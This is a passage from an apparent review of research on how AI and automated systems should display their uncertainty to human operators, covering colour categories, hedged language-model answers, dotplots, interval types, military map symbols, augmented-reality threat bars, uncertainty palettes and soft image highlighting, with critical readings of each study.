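| VI | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
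| IX | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

In Markus and colleagues' study, the system ranked the correct reply second in two of the ten emails. On email IX, the two yellow lights made the replies look equally good, which may have prompted people to read both, whereas the numbers clearly favoured the wrong reply. On email VI, the researchers suggest that the red light misled people by making the second reply look much worse than the first.

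That explanation of email VI makes sense only if the second reply was the right one, and the paper is inconsistent about this. It first names IV and IX as the emails the system got wrong, but then discusses VI and IX as if they were the wrong ones. If the system was right about email VI, the people in the colour group who made mistakes rejected a correct first choice, and the red light on the second reply is a poor explanation for their mistakes.

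The experiment is also a weak test of which display is better. None of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for comparing nine emails (everyone answered the tenth correctly). The emails always came in the same order, and some may have been harder than others. More importantly, when the system is wrong about an email, whichever display makes people doubt its first choice will look better. If the scores were calibrated, a first choice marked 0.57 would be right more often than a second choice marked 0.43. Over many such emails, two yellow lights would help only if people could tell which reply was right by reading them. Participants also rated the work as slightly more effortful with colours, though the difference wasn't significant.

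The two emails with reported scores show how much the colours depend on where designers set the boundaries. The display gave the same colour to two scores 0.14 apart but different colours to two scores 0.26 apart. The customer-service task did not require the boundary between red and yellow to lie between 0.24 and 0.43.

Boundaries should follow the decision thresholds, so that a change of colour means a change in the best action. Recall the doctor who should dismiss a possible bleed below about 3%, treat it above 70%, and order another scan in between. Dividing the scale into equal thirds would give this doctor the wrong colour for many patients:

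| Chance of a bleed | Best action | Colour with equal thirds | Colour with boundaries at 3% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Dismiss | Green | Green |
| 10% | Order a scan | Green | Yellow |
| 30% | Order a scan | Green | Yellow |
| 50% | Order a scan | Yellow | Yellow |
| 80% | Treat | Red | Red |

If the colour categories split the probability scale into equal thirds, a doctor who trusted the green light would send home a patient with a 30% chance of a bleed. Moving the boundaries between colours corrects this without adding anything to the screen.

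However, one set of boundaries can't suit everyone, because thresholds differ between patients and between tasks. Where they differ a lot, the display should include the number as well as the colour. The colours also need a stated meaning. Red could mean that a bleed is likely or that the software is unsure, and these call for different responses. A short label such as "order a scan" shows which response is needed, and also helps the roughly one man in twelve who has trouble telling red from green.

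### Marked text

A language model's answer may contain several claims, some much more doubtful than others. A single score for the whole answer can't show which claim to check, so designers have tried scoring smaller parts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether this helps. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer that a language model had written in advance. Four answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

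Everyone read the same answers, but with different information about uncertainty. One group saw none, and another saw a single score for the whole answer, drawn as a bar. A third group saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. The last group saw the text with uncertain words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the model | Followed a link | Final answers correct |
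|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | No significant change | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Shading on single words | 73% | No significant change | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading single words made people agree with the model more often, by about the same amount when it was right (from 83% to 89%) as when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). People who saw the diagram followed fewer links and did fewer web searches, but they did not agree with the model more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores in the diagram instead of checking the facts elsewhere.

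The shading was based on the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. This measures how predictable the word was, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Before a drug dose, a model might split its probability between "about" and "around", so a harmless word is marked red, and then assign a high probability to the wrong dose, which is left unmarked. A reader could easily take the unmarked dose as verified. Some participants said the shading showed them where to look, but others called it "visual noise".

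Marking small parts of an answer might still work, because the experiment didn't test the level of detail alone. The scores in the bar and the diagram came from prompting the model to rate its own confidence, so the groups also differed in the source of the scores and in the graphics. The researchers deliberately left the scores as overconfident as those of existing systems, and better scores might have produced better decisions. But a hospital that wants doctors to check doubtful claims against the patient's records has reason to be wary of a display that makes an answer look already checked, given the drop in link-following.

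### Hedged wording

A language model's own sentences can also express uncertainty. Microsoft's design guidance *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* suggests phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to discourage over-reliance. It draws on *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 404 people. Later papers agree that first-person hedges made people rely less on the model, but differ on whether the hedges helped people reject its errors in particular.

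This distinction matters because a hedge that makes people doubt everything equally is of little use. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the distinction with recorded conversations in which a person told an AI model which puzzle piece to place. The 210 participants took the person's role and decided whether to accept each move. Most could not see the board and had to rely on the model's message. The model had chosen the right piece 36% of the time.

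| What participants read | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with hedges added only to wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with hedges added when the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% |

The hedges in the third row worked very well, but the researchers had to know the right answers to place them. A real system would have to use its own uncertainty, as in the fourth row. Of the moves hedged this way, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedges were close to random. Acceptance of correct moves fell from 87% to 49% when they were hedged, though only 13 moves were in this group. Acceptance of unhedged errors rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the plain wording as a sign of certainty.

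Badly placed hedges do more damage when the system is usually right. If a system were right 90% of the time and people reacted as they did in this experiment, they would accept a correct move or refuse a wrong one 75% of the time with a precise description alone. Adding hedges based on the model's own uncertainty would lower this to 59%. Before adding hedges, a design team should therefore measure how well the score that triggers them separates correct outputs from wrong ones.

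The precise description, which needed no estimate of uncertainty, reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of correct ones unchanged, because people could compare the piece the model had placed with the one they had asked for. A medical system could similarly name the scan and region its answer refers to, so that a doctor can see at once if either is wrong.

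## Graphs of probability, ranges and change over time

A percentage is enough to show how confident a system is that a scan shows a bleed. When a system predicts a quantity, such as the time at which a patient will deteriorate, many different values could turn out to be right, so the operator needs to see the possible values and how probable they are. This usually takes a graph.

### One forecast as six graphs

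Suppose hospital software predicts when a patient will deteriorate enough to need intensive care. It estimates a 50% chance that this will happen within seven hours, and a 15% chance that it will happen before the next ward round, in four hours. A nurse who wants to know the chance of deterioration before the round can find the 15% much more easily on some graphs than on others.

| Graph | What the software draws | How the nurse finds the chance before the round |
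|---|---|---|
| Interval, or error bar | A line from 3.5 to 14 hours, with an 80% chance of containing the true time | Only roughly: 10% lies before 3.5 hours, so the answer is somewhat above 10% |
| Density plot | A curve that is highest at the most probable time, about five hours | Estimate the share of the area under the curve that lies before four hours |
| Gradient plot | A strip that is darkest at the most probable time | Estimate the share of the shading that lies before four hours |
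| Cumulative curve | A line rising from 0% to 100%, whose height is the chance of deterioration by each time | Read the height at four hours: 15% |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots along the time axis, each worth 5% | Count the dots before four hours: 3 × 5% = 15% |
| Hypothetical outcome plot | An animation in which each frame shows one possible time | Watch how often the mark falls before four hours: about 3 frames in 20 |

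Kay, Kola and colleagues designed the quantile dotplot to show bus arrival times on phones (*When (ish) is My Bus?*, 2016). For this patient, the software finds the times by which the chance of deterioration reaches 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on up to 97.5%, and puts a dot at each. The first four dots fall at 2.4, 3.2, 3.8 and 4.2 hours, so three come before the round. The software stacks dots that would overlap, which gives the plot roughly the shape of a density curve. Twenty random draws would also give 20 dots, but the number before the round would vary between redraws, usually from one to five.

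The nurse can use the same plot to answer other questions. If the round is two hours late, eight dots come before it, so the risk rises to 40%. If the ward monitors patients more closely when their chance of deteriorating before the round is above 10%, three dots are enough to act on. A cumulative curve can answer the same questions, but the most probable time is harder to find because it is where the curve is steepest.

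Twenty dots are too few to show small risks. A 2% chance produces no dot, so a doctor who dismisses a danger only when its probability is below 3% needs more dots or a number. Gaps between dots can also mislead. The last two dots for this patient fall at about 15 and 20 hours, yet there is still a 3% chance that the patient will deteriorate between 16 and 19 hours. Hullman warns in *Subtleties of discretized density plots* that readers have to mentally spread such dots out, which is the kind of reasoning the dots were meant to spare them.

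All six graphs assume that the patient will deteriorate sooner or later. If there is a 40% chance that this won't happen, eight of the 20 dots belong in a separate box marked "no deterioration". Only two of the remaining 12 would then fall before the round.

### Experiments with bus riders

Kay and colleagues tested their dots on 541 people, about 90% of whom already used a bus-arrival app. Participants looked at several kinds of graph and estimated probabilities, such as the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes. Their estimates varied least when the graph had 20 dots. For a true probability of 50%, the standard deviation was about 11 percentage points, compared with nearly 13 for density plots. Plots with 100 dots were no better than density plots, perhaps because people judged the area instead of counting the dots.

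This is a small improvement, and participants found density plots more attractive. But with 20 dots, people who felt more confident in their estimates also tended to be slightly more accurate, which was not the case with the other graphs. Hullman adds that people can recognise up to about four objects at a glance, so the nurse may not need to count three dots.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested whether such graphs lead to better decisions. They had 408 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk each decide 40 times when to leave for a bus stop. In one version, participants earned 8 coins for each minute watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. After each decision, they learned when the bus had come. Their coins determined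 a small cash bonus.

Each participant used one of ten displays. The control display showed only the most probable arrival time, and the others added a graph or a sentence about the uncertainty. The researchers scored each decision by its average payoff over all the times the bus might have come, so that luck would not affect the results.

By the last round, decisions with 50-dot plots were worth 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than with the control display (plausible range 2 to 8 points). Decisions with the control display therefore fell about 8 points short of the best payoff, and the dot plots removed more than half of that loss. The dot plots also made people more consistent, lowering the standard deviation of their scores from about 7 points to 3. Cumulative curves, which have a reputation for being hard to read, did almost as well as the dot plots and better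 than density plots and intervals.

Some participants read a sentence that gave a time and the chance that the bus would come then or later. Sentences with a 99% or 60% chance worked nearly as well as 20 dots, but those with 85% were hardly better than the control display. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that people treated 85% as almost certain. They also point out that a sentence gives only one point on the curve, which may not be the one that matters for the decision. On a ward where the time of the next round never changes, "15% chance of deterioration before the round" would be enough without a graph.

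### How people misread ranges

The interval in the patient's forecast runs from 3.5 to 14 hours. A nurse could easily take 3.5 hours as the earliest time the patient might deteriorate, but one in ten patients with this forecast will deteriorate sooner. Fernandes and colleagues describe the same error with weather forecasts, where people take the lower end of a range for the day's high temperature to be the day's low. In both cases, the reader mistakes a statement about probability for a fixed boundary. Labelling the 3.5-hour end of the line "1 in 10 deteriorate before this" would make the mistake less likely.

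An interval can also describe an average instead of an individual. Suppose the hospital has records of 2,500 similar patients, who deteriorated after 8.1 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 hours. The standard deviation measures how much individual patients differ. The *standard error* measures how precisely the records determine the average:

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of patients)

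The standard error of the average here is 4.7 / 50, or about 0.09 hours. The 80% interval for the average, called a *confidence interval*, therefore runs from about 8.0 to 8.2 hours. The 80% interval for the next patient, called a *prediction interval*, still runs from 3.5 to 14 hours. More records would narrow the confidence interval but hardly change the prediction interval. A nurse who saw "8.0 to 8.2 hours" beside a patient's name would think it safe to wait for the round.

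Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, measured the effect of this confusion. Participants imagined a contest to slide a boulder furthest across ice, and could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

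Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, of about 99 to 101 metres and 103 to 105. Others saw 95% prediction intervals for individual slides, of about 70 to 130 and 74 to 134. Those who saw confidence intervals thought, on average, that the special boulder would win 86% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. They would also pay 80 "Ice Dollars" to rent it, compared with 50, although the better odds were worth only 17.5.

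A caption explaining both kinds of interval narrowed the gap in price but did not close it (72 against 54). In a second experiment, keeping the confidence intervals but stretching the axis to cover the range of individual slides helped less than switching to prediction intervals or animated draws.

Experts make similar mistakes. Hofman and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Belia and colleagues, who asked researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to position error bars on a graph. Most did not understand how overlap between the bars relates to statistical significance. For example, two groups of patients might have average recovery times 1.5 hours apart, each with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus one hour. The bars overlap, but the difference is statistically significant if the groups are independent. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and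 colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments in which even experts confused the precision of an average with the predictability of individual outcomes.

Labels often don't help readers interpret error bars. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed a standard error, 42% showed a standard deviation and 5% had no explanation. On a clinical or military screen, the bar should describe the case in front of the operator and be labeled that way.

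### Animated draws

A hypothetical outcome plot is most useful for comparing uncertain quantities. Suppose two patients may deteriorate and a nurse must judge who is likely to need the one free intensive care bed first. The nurse can watch an animation that marks when each patient might deteriorate, and notice how often one patient's mark comes before the other's. With two separate density plots, the nurse would have to combine the curves mentally. Separate plots also can't show whether the two quantities tend to rise and fall together, as the arrival times of two aircraft in the same formation would.

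Hullman, Resnick and Adar introduced hypothetical outcome plots in 2015 and compared them with error bars and with violin plots, which show probability as the width of a shape. Kale, Nguyen and colleagues summarise the results in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (2018). The animated plots were about as good as the static graphs for questions about one quantity and much better for questions about several. The static graphs were better only for estimating the average of a quantity that varied widely.

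The main drawback of animation is the time it takes. At 2.5 frames a second, 20 frames last eight seconds, whereas a nurse can take in three dots almost at once. An operator who looks away may also miss the few frames that show a rare danger. Hullman adds that viewers may mistake the frames for records of real past events, but asks how much this matters if their decisions improve anyway. It could matter a great deal in a hospital, because a doctor who thinks the software has seen 20 patients just like this one will trust it too much.

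### Trends and bands

Kale, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether animation helps people recognise a trend. Participants played a newspaper editor who sees a year of monthly job figures and must decide whether the job market is growing or flat. Two reference graphs beside the figures showed what a growing market and a flat market might look like. Fifty people judged 60 cases using reference graphs with error bars and 60 using animated reference graphs.

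Animation let people recognise the trend from weaker evidence, by 0.68 units on a scale where each extra unit makes one trend ten times as probable relative to the other. A second experiment compared animated lines with a static graph of 50 overlaid lines. Animation again helped when the lines changed every 0.4 seconds, but the benefit was smaller and not statistically reliable when they changed every 0.1 seconds. Most of the benefit came from a minority of participants who did very badly with the other displays, mainly the static lines.

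A more common way to show an uncertain trend is a line with a shaded band around it. To draw the band, the software calculates a range for each hour and joins the ends of the ranges. As with a single interval, the reader needs to know whether the band covers the average of many patients or this patient. A band is harder to interpret than a single interval because each range normally applies to one moment, not to the whole period.

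Suppose a graph forecasts a patient's blood pressure at each of the next six hours, with an 80% band whose lower edge always lies on the danger level. At each hour, there is a 10% chance that the pressure will be below that level. The chance that it will be below the level at least once depends on how the readings are related, which the band does not show. That chance would be 47% (1 − 0.9⁶) if the readings were independent, but only 10% if they always rose and fell together. For real readings, it would probably be somewhere in between.

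To decide whether to stay nearby, a doctor needs to know the chance of at least one dangerous reading. The software could draw 20 possible paths instead of a shaded band so that the doctor could count how many cross the danger level. If the paths are hard to tell apart, text such as "30% chance of dangerously low pressure in the next six hours" is easier to use. The experiments with job figures support showing individual outcomes in general, but they did not compare lines with shaded bands.

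Graphs can also plot the system's confidence over time, as in a display that researchers tested with pilots. An operator should not confuse a trend in confidence with a trend in the patient's condition, because falling confidence doesn't necessarily mean that the patient is getting worse.

### Whether better estimates lead to better decisions

A graph that helps people estimate a probability accurately may not lead to the best decisions. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) asked 622 people to manage an imaginary sports team. Each graph showed the points the team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated the chance that the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay an imaginary $1 million for the player to improve their chance of winning a $3.17 million prize. Paying was worthwhile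 only if the chance of scoring more was above 74%.

| Graph | Average error in estimated chance | Decisions when possible scores varied little | Decisions when possible scores varied a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile dotplot | 8.6 points | Too willing to pay | Too willing to pay |
| Density plot | 12.4 points | About right | Too willing to pay, but among the least biased |
| Animated draws | 14.0 points | Too reluctant to pay | Too willing to pay |
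| Interval | 14.8 points | Too reluctant to pay | Too willing to pay, but among the least biased |

Dotplots were clearly the best for estimating, but density plots led to less biased decisions. However, when scores varied little, adding a line to mark the average removed the bias in decisions with dotplots. People who used dotplots also responded to smaller differences in the player's value, although this advantage was only about one percentage point.

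The spread of the scores had a larger effect on decisions than the choice of graph. When scores varied a lot, the average participant paid for a player even when the chance of winning was about 9.5 percentage points too low to justify the cost. Of the 442 people who gave usable descriptions of how they read the graphs, 62% mentioned only the distance between the two sets of scores and not their spread. This would explain the overspending, since a player of the same value produced a larger distance on the graph when scores varied more. A doctor comparing two treatments on such a graph could make the same mistake, so stating the chance that one treatment works better than the other would be safer.

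*Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) compared judging with deciding more directly. The researchers ran two experiments with 601 people in total, using dotplots, density plots and bars whose length showed a probability. Participants saw five options with different costs, rewards and chances of success. Half the participants said which option was best, and the others said which they would choose. The first experiment found no clear difference, possibly because many people got nearly everything right. In the second, harder experiment, decisions were slightly more accurate than judgments, the reverse of what the researchers expected.

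In the experiments by Oral and colleagues, the two tasks differed only in their wording, and participants earned nothing extra for good answers. Both groups chose an option, whereas Kale, Kay and Hullman asked for a numerical estimate as well as a choice. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how estimates affect decisions, but they are another reason not to assume that a graph that does well on one task will do well on another.

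For a Clemson University dissertation, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) asked 100 young adults to choose prescription drug plans with a computer's advice. Some saw the computer's confidence as a number, a pie chart with a number, a category or a cartoon face, while others did not see it. The type of display had no effect on their trust in the advice, and people who saw the computer's confidence did no better than those who didn't.

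The task may have given participants little chance to benefit. In half of the trials, the computer was correct 67% of the time whatever confidence it displayed, so people were right to ignore the figure. They had 45 seconds to compare 15 plans, too little time to check the advice properly, and anyone who rejected it had to pick from four other plans. Only about 20 people used each display, and none saw a dotplot, density plot or interval. The dissertation is better evidence that a confidence display can fail altogether than that all graphs are equally good.

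### Using these graphs on a ward or in a command post

Fernandes and colleagues think their results may extend to other decisions in which people need to estimate the probability of a range of outcomes and no single range is always the right one. The nurse's decision fits this description, as does that of an air defence crew who want to know how likely an unidentified aircraft is to come within range before they can identify it. The nurse and the crew should be able to count dots as easily as bus riders can, but whether they use the result well depends on conditions that differ from those in the experiments.

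The bus riders made 40 decisions in about ten minutes and learned the outcome each time, and the 97% figure describes their performance at the end of this practice. A nurse may wait weeks to see 40 patients with similar forecasts, and early treatment can hide whether a forecast was right. An air defence crew may never get that much feedback. A hospital or an army could make up for this by training operators on past or simulated cases with known outcomes, which might take no longer than the bus experiment.

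The forecasts in that experiment were also perfectly calibrated, because the computer drew each bus's arrival time from the same distribution it displayed. In real use, dataset shift or an adversary can make forecasts wrong, and a clear graph would then lead operators to the wrong decision more reliably. The bus riders knew only what the screen showed about the bus, whereas a nurse can also see the patient, so the experiment does not show how well people combine a graph with their own observations.

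Screen size and the number of other tasks also matter. A ward display with 50 dots for each of 20 patients would have 1,000 dots, and a command post may track more than 20 aircraft. Dots or bars over a soldier's target also cover part of the view. In a preliminary experiment, Price had 29 people read confidence displays while playing a block-matching game. They took 1.60 seconds to read a pie chart with a number and 1.98 seconds to read one without a number, so adding a number can make a graph quicker to read.

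A ward overview could therefore show only "15% before next round" for each patient and open the dotplot when a nurse selects that patient. A crew with a minute to decide should see the probability for the time when they must act, with the full graph available if they can wait.

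## Confidence on maps, symbols and images

Sometimes the uncertainty concerns one part of an image, such as a single aircraft on a crowded map or one edge of a tumour. Marking it there can hide what the operator is judging, whereas "80%" printed beside a scan leaves the whole scan visible. Blurring the uncertain part of a head scan would prevent the radiologist from telling whether a smudge was blood or calcium, and fading uncertain aircraft on a radar screen might cause the crew to overlook the ones that most needed checking.

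*Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian Defence Force, warns that uncertainty displays must not obscure or clutter the information itself. It distinguishes intrinsic techniques, which change the appearance of the symbol or image, from extrinsic techniques, which add something to it, such as an arrow or a bar. Changing a symbol takes no extra space but uses a visual property that may already carry other information. Adding a mark leaves the symbol unchanged but can cover nearby information.

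### Blur, transparency and other changes to a symbol

In *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, MacEachren, Roth and colleagues (2012) asked 72 people who studied or worked with maps to rate how logical sets of symbols for uncertainty were, from 1 to 7. Each set had three simple symbols, ordered from certain to uncertain, that differed in a single property. Participants saw each property in both directions, for example with the lighter symbol as the less certain one and then with the darker one.

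The table gives the ratings for the direction that people preferred. The experiment did not cover the problems in the last column.

| Property | Less certain symbol | Average rating | Possible problem on a real screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Fuzzier | Above 5 | Hides edges and fine detail |
| Position | Further from the centre of its circle | Above 5 | Looks like a different location |
| Lightness | Lighter | Above 5 | Changes how dense tissue appears on a scan |
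| Arrangement of small marks | Less orderly | 4 to 5 | Needs a large symbol |
| Size | Smaller | 4 to 5 | Looks like a smaller object |
| Transparency | More obscured | 4 to 5 | Makes the symbol easy to miss |
| Colour saturation | Neither direction rated well | Below 4 | Makes red and blue harder to tell apart |
| Hue, orientation or shape | Neither direction rated well | Below 4 | May already show identity, heading or type |

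The low rating for saturation surprised MacEachren and colleagues because earlier work often recommended greyer colours for uncertain data. They also tested the coarseness of a texture but did not class it as good, acceptable or poor. Texture is practical on a map because thin hatching leaves the colour underneath visible, but on a scan an added texture could be mistaken for that of the tissue.

A high rating does not show that a symbol leads to better decisions. *Where Are You?*, a study of GPS-like displays, points out that relying on ratings assumes that a symbol which conveys a sense of uncertainty also helps people reason about it. In a second experiment, MacEachren and colleagues had 30 people compare two map regions, each with nine symbols, and choose the less certain region. Blur and lightness worked about equally well. People took longer to compare pictorial symbols, such as a bullseye,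 than simple ones (3.8 seconds against 3.1) and were no more accurate with them overall.

The symbols in both experiments showed only uncertainty, but an aircraft symbol must also show what the aircraft is. One way to show both is to use a different visual property for each. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) uses circles whose size shows a quantity and whose blur shows its uncertainty. A very blurred circle has no clear edge, though, so its size is harder to judge.

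### Military symbols

NATO's symbol standard, APP-6, and its American counterpart, MIL-STD-2525, put each unit or aircraft in a frame that shows its identity. For land units, the frame is a rectangle if friendly and a diamond if hostile. The standards also have two intermediate identities. An "assumed friend" is probably friendly, judging by its behaviour or origin, and a "suspect" is potentially hostile on the same kind of evidence. Recent versions draw these as the friendly or hostile frame with a dashed outline, while older versions added a question mark.

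A dashed outline suits a crowded map because it takes up no extra space and doesn't hide the icon inside. However, US Army symbols also use a dashed frame for a unit's planned position, so one frame can't show both a doubtful identity and a planned position. The two intermediate identities also have no stated probabilities, so one program might mark an aircraft as a suspect at a probability of 55% and another at 90%.

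As with colour categories, designers can fix this by tying the label to a decision. If a crew should query any aircraft with more than a 10% chance of being hostile, and may fire only above 98%, "suspect" could mean that the chance is between 10% and 98% and that the crew should look for more evidence.

Designers could show a probability as well as a label by adding a small pie chart or a random mesh, which is a patch of scattered cells where the share of coloured cells shows the probability. They could join either one to the identity mark or place it separately. An operator checking the identity is unlikely to miss the probability if the two are joined. A pie chart is easier to read exactly, but a mesh might be enough for a soldier who needs only a quick impression.

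Chung and Wark describe a target identification study in which people did worse when an uncertainty symbol had a written confidence level beside it than when the symbol appeared alone. They suggest that the text overloaded people.

Operators may not look at probabilities that stay hidden until they ask for them. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways to show the probabilities of a target's possible identities on a military map, a permanent label and a dot that revealed the probabilities when the user moved the pointer over it. Users understood the situation better with the label, but the sample was small. Permanent labels would also cover one another on a map with many targets, so software could keep them only for targets whose probabilities are close to a decision threshold.

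### Threat estimates above a soldier's target

An augmented-reality headset draws computer graphics over a soldier's view of the real scene. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) simulated such a headset in virtual reality with 36 American soldiers and analysed data from 29 of them. In each trial, a uniformed figure walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to decide from its camouflage whether it was friendly or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

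The researchers blended the two sides' camouflage patterns to make some figures ambiguous. In every trial, a box surrounded the figure. In some trials, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed the computer's estimate of the threat, from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". The computer updated this estimate ten times a second, and the estimate became more accurate as the figure approached.

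Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that either version of the estimates changed the overall error rate, though they had expected the estimates to reduce errors, especially when shown as dots. When the camouflage was almost evenly mixed, soldiers were wrong 48% of the time, which is close to guessing, so a good estimate could have helped them considerably.

For distant figures in unmixed camouflage, the type of error appeared to change:

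| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong (95% interval) | "Friendly" answers that were wrong (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Box alone | 18% (6% to 34%) | 38% (28% to 49%) |
| Box and bar | 39% (printed as 1% to 22%) | 39% (23% to 44%) |
| Box and dots | 33% (20% to 47%) | 37% (25% to 49%) |

A wrong "enemy" answer means the soldier would have shot at someone on their own side. With the box alone, soldiers seemed to say "enemy" only when they were fairly sure, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to training against friendly fire. With the bar or dots, this caution disappeared. The researchers interpret this as greater trust in the computer when the target is hard to see. This trust was harmful here because wrong "enemy" answers became more common and wrong "friendly" answers did not become rarer.

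The evidence for this change is weak. The intervals are wide, and those for the box alone and the dots overlap considerably. The interval printed for the bar does not contain the bar's estimate of 39%. It is identical to an interval printed nearby for the box alone, so it may be a copying mistake. The researchers compared "enemy" with "friendly" answers under each display, but they did not directly test whether wrong "enemy" answers were more common with the bar than without it.

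If the effect is real, timing may explain it. Soldiers saw a running score and answered after 3.3 seconds on average, when the estimate for a distant figure was still rough. A bar at 80% doesn't show that the estimate will be more reliable in a few seconds. The crew that shot down the Tornado faced a similar problem, since the Patriot's computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. A display could leave the bar empty until the estimate is accurate enough to act on, or show that the estimate is still changing.

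### Palettes that merge colours

Maps often use colour to show a quantity in each area, such as the estimated number of mines in each square of sea. To show uncertainty as well, designers commonly use hue for the quantity and make the colour paler or greyer where uncertainty is greater. Eight levels of quantity and four of uncertainty require 32 colours, many of which look alike.

Correll, Moritz and Heer (2018), in *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes*, proposed using fewer colours as uncertainty grows. In one software version, *Variance suppressing uncertainty palette*, the number of colours halves with each step. For estimates from 0 to 80 mines, four levels of uncertainty would need only 15 colours:

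| Uncertainty | Number of colours | Range that each colour covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8 | 10 mines |
| Fairly low | 4 | 20 mines |
| Fairly high | 2 | 40 mines |
| Highest | 1 | All 80 mines |

Two squares with estimates of 45 and 55 mines have different colours when uncertainty is lowest. At the next level of uncertainty, one colour covers estimates from 40 to 60, so the squares look the same and a captain can't give much weight to a difference that may be due to chance.

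Correll and colleagues tested their palettes in an online experiment. According to the study materials, participants had to find places with a given value and uncertainty in one task, and place five tokens on a map of predicted danger in another. People gave more weight to uncertainty with the merging palettes than with ordinary two-way ones. Giving it more weight isn't always better, because the right weight depends on the decision. On the mine map, the most uncertain squares would all be the same dull colour, and a captain could mistake them for empty water when they might hold 80 mines. A label such as "not surveyed" would prevent this.

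The merging also depends on where the boundaries lie. Estimates of 35 and 45 mines are as close together as 45 and 55, but 40 is a boundary at every level of uncertainty except the highest, so 35 and 45 keep different colours until that level. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) makes a similar criticism, that designers must already know which pattern they want to hide and set up the palette to hide it.

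Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, tested whether maps hide patterns that are probably due to chance. They adapted the familiar test for colour blindness, in which people look for a number among coloured dots, by hiding numbers among the coloured regions of a map. A good map should make the number harder to see as the data become less certain. The supplementary material reports how quickly visibility fell for one size of difference between the number and its background:

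| Type of map | How it shows uncertainty | Change in visibility as uncertainty rose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Not at all | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Ordinary two-way palette | Greyer colours | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Merging palette | Fewer and greyer colours | −0.58 |
| Pixel map | Each region contains many small cells, coloured by random draws from its possible values | −0.52 |
| Transparency map | Random draws overlap as see-through layers | −0.54 |

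The ordinary two-way palette therefore did almost nothing to stop people from seeing chance patterns, although it showed the uncertainty of every region. Mason and colleagues argue that hiding unreliable patterns conflicts with showing how uncertain each place is. An analyst looking for clusters of disease may want weak patterns to disappear, while a commander deciding where to send a drone wants the uncertain areas to stand out.

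### Highlighting parts of an image

Software that searches images for tumours or vehicles usually draws a box around anything that scores above a cut-off. The box shows where to look but not how confident the software is, and it draws attention away from the rest of the image. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) cites a medical study in which marking the wrong place caused twice as many missed targets as marking nothing.

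Kneusel and Mozer tested "soft" highlighting, which colours the whole image according to the software's confidence. They used black-and-white satellite photographs and a neural network trained to find McDonald's restaurants. The software tinted each point a stronger red where a restaurant was more likely but kept the point's original lightness, so all the detail in the photograph remained visible. This works because a black-and-white image contains no colour information. The method would suit an X-ray, but on a colour photograph of a skin lesion it would destroy colour information that a dermatologist needs.

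In one experiment, 90 online participants each searched 36 photographs, two-thirds of which contained a restaurant. They could keep guessing until they found it or gave up. They found 70.7% of the restaurants with soft highlighting, 62.8% with boxes and 43.9% with no help. Soft highlighting also helped people find restaurants that were too doubtful to get a box because the network gave them a probability below 50%. However, people took longer to decide that a photograph had no restaurant with soft highlighting (11.3 seconds) than with boxes (9.6 seconds).

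Another 90 people had only one guess per photograph. They found 34% of the restaurants with soft highlighting, 29% with boxes and 18% with no help. Both kinds of highlighting also led people to report restaurants more often in photographs that had none. Kneusel and Mozer combined hits and false alarms into a measure of discrimination, on which random guessing scores 0. Soft highlighting scored 2.70, boxes 2.49 and people alone 1.90, while the network alone scored about 2.0 to 2.2.

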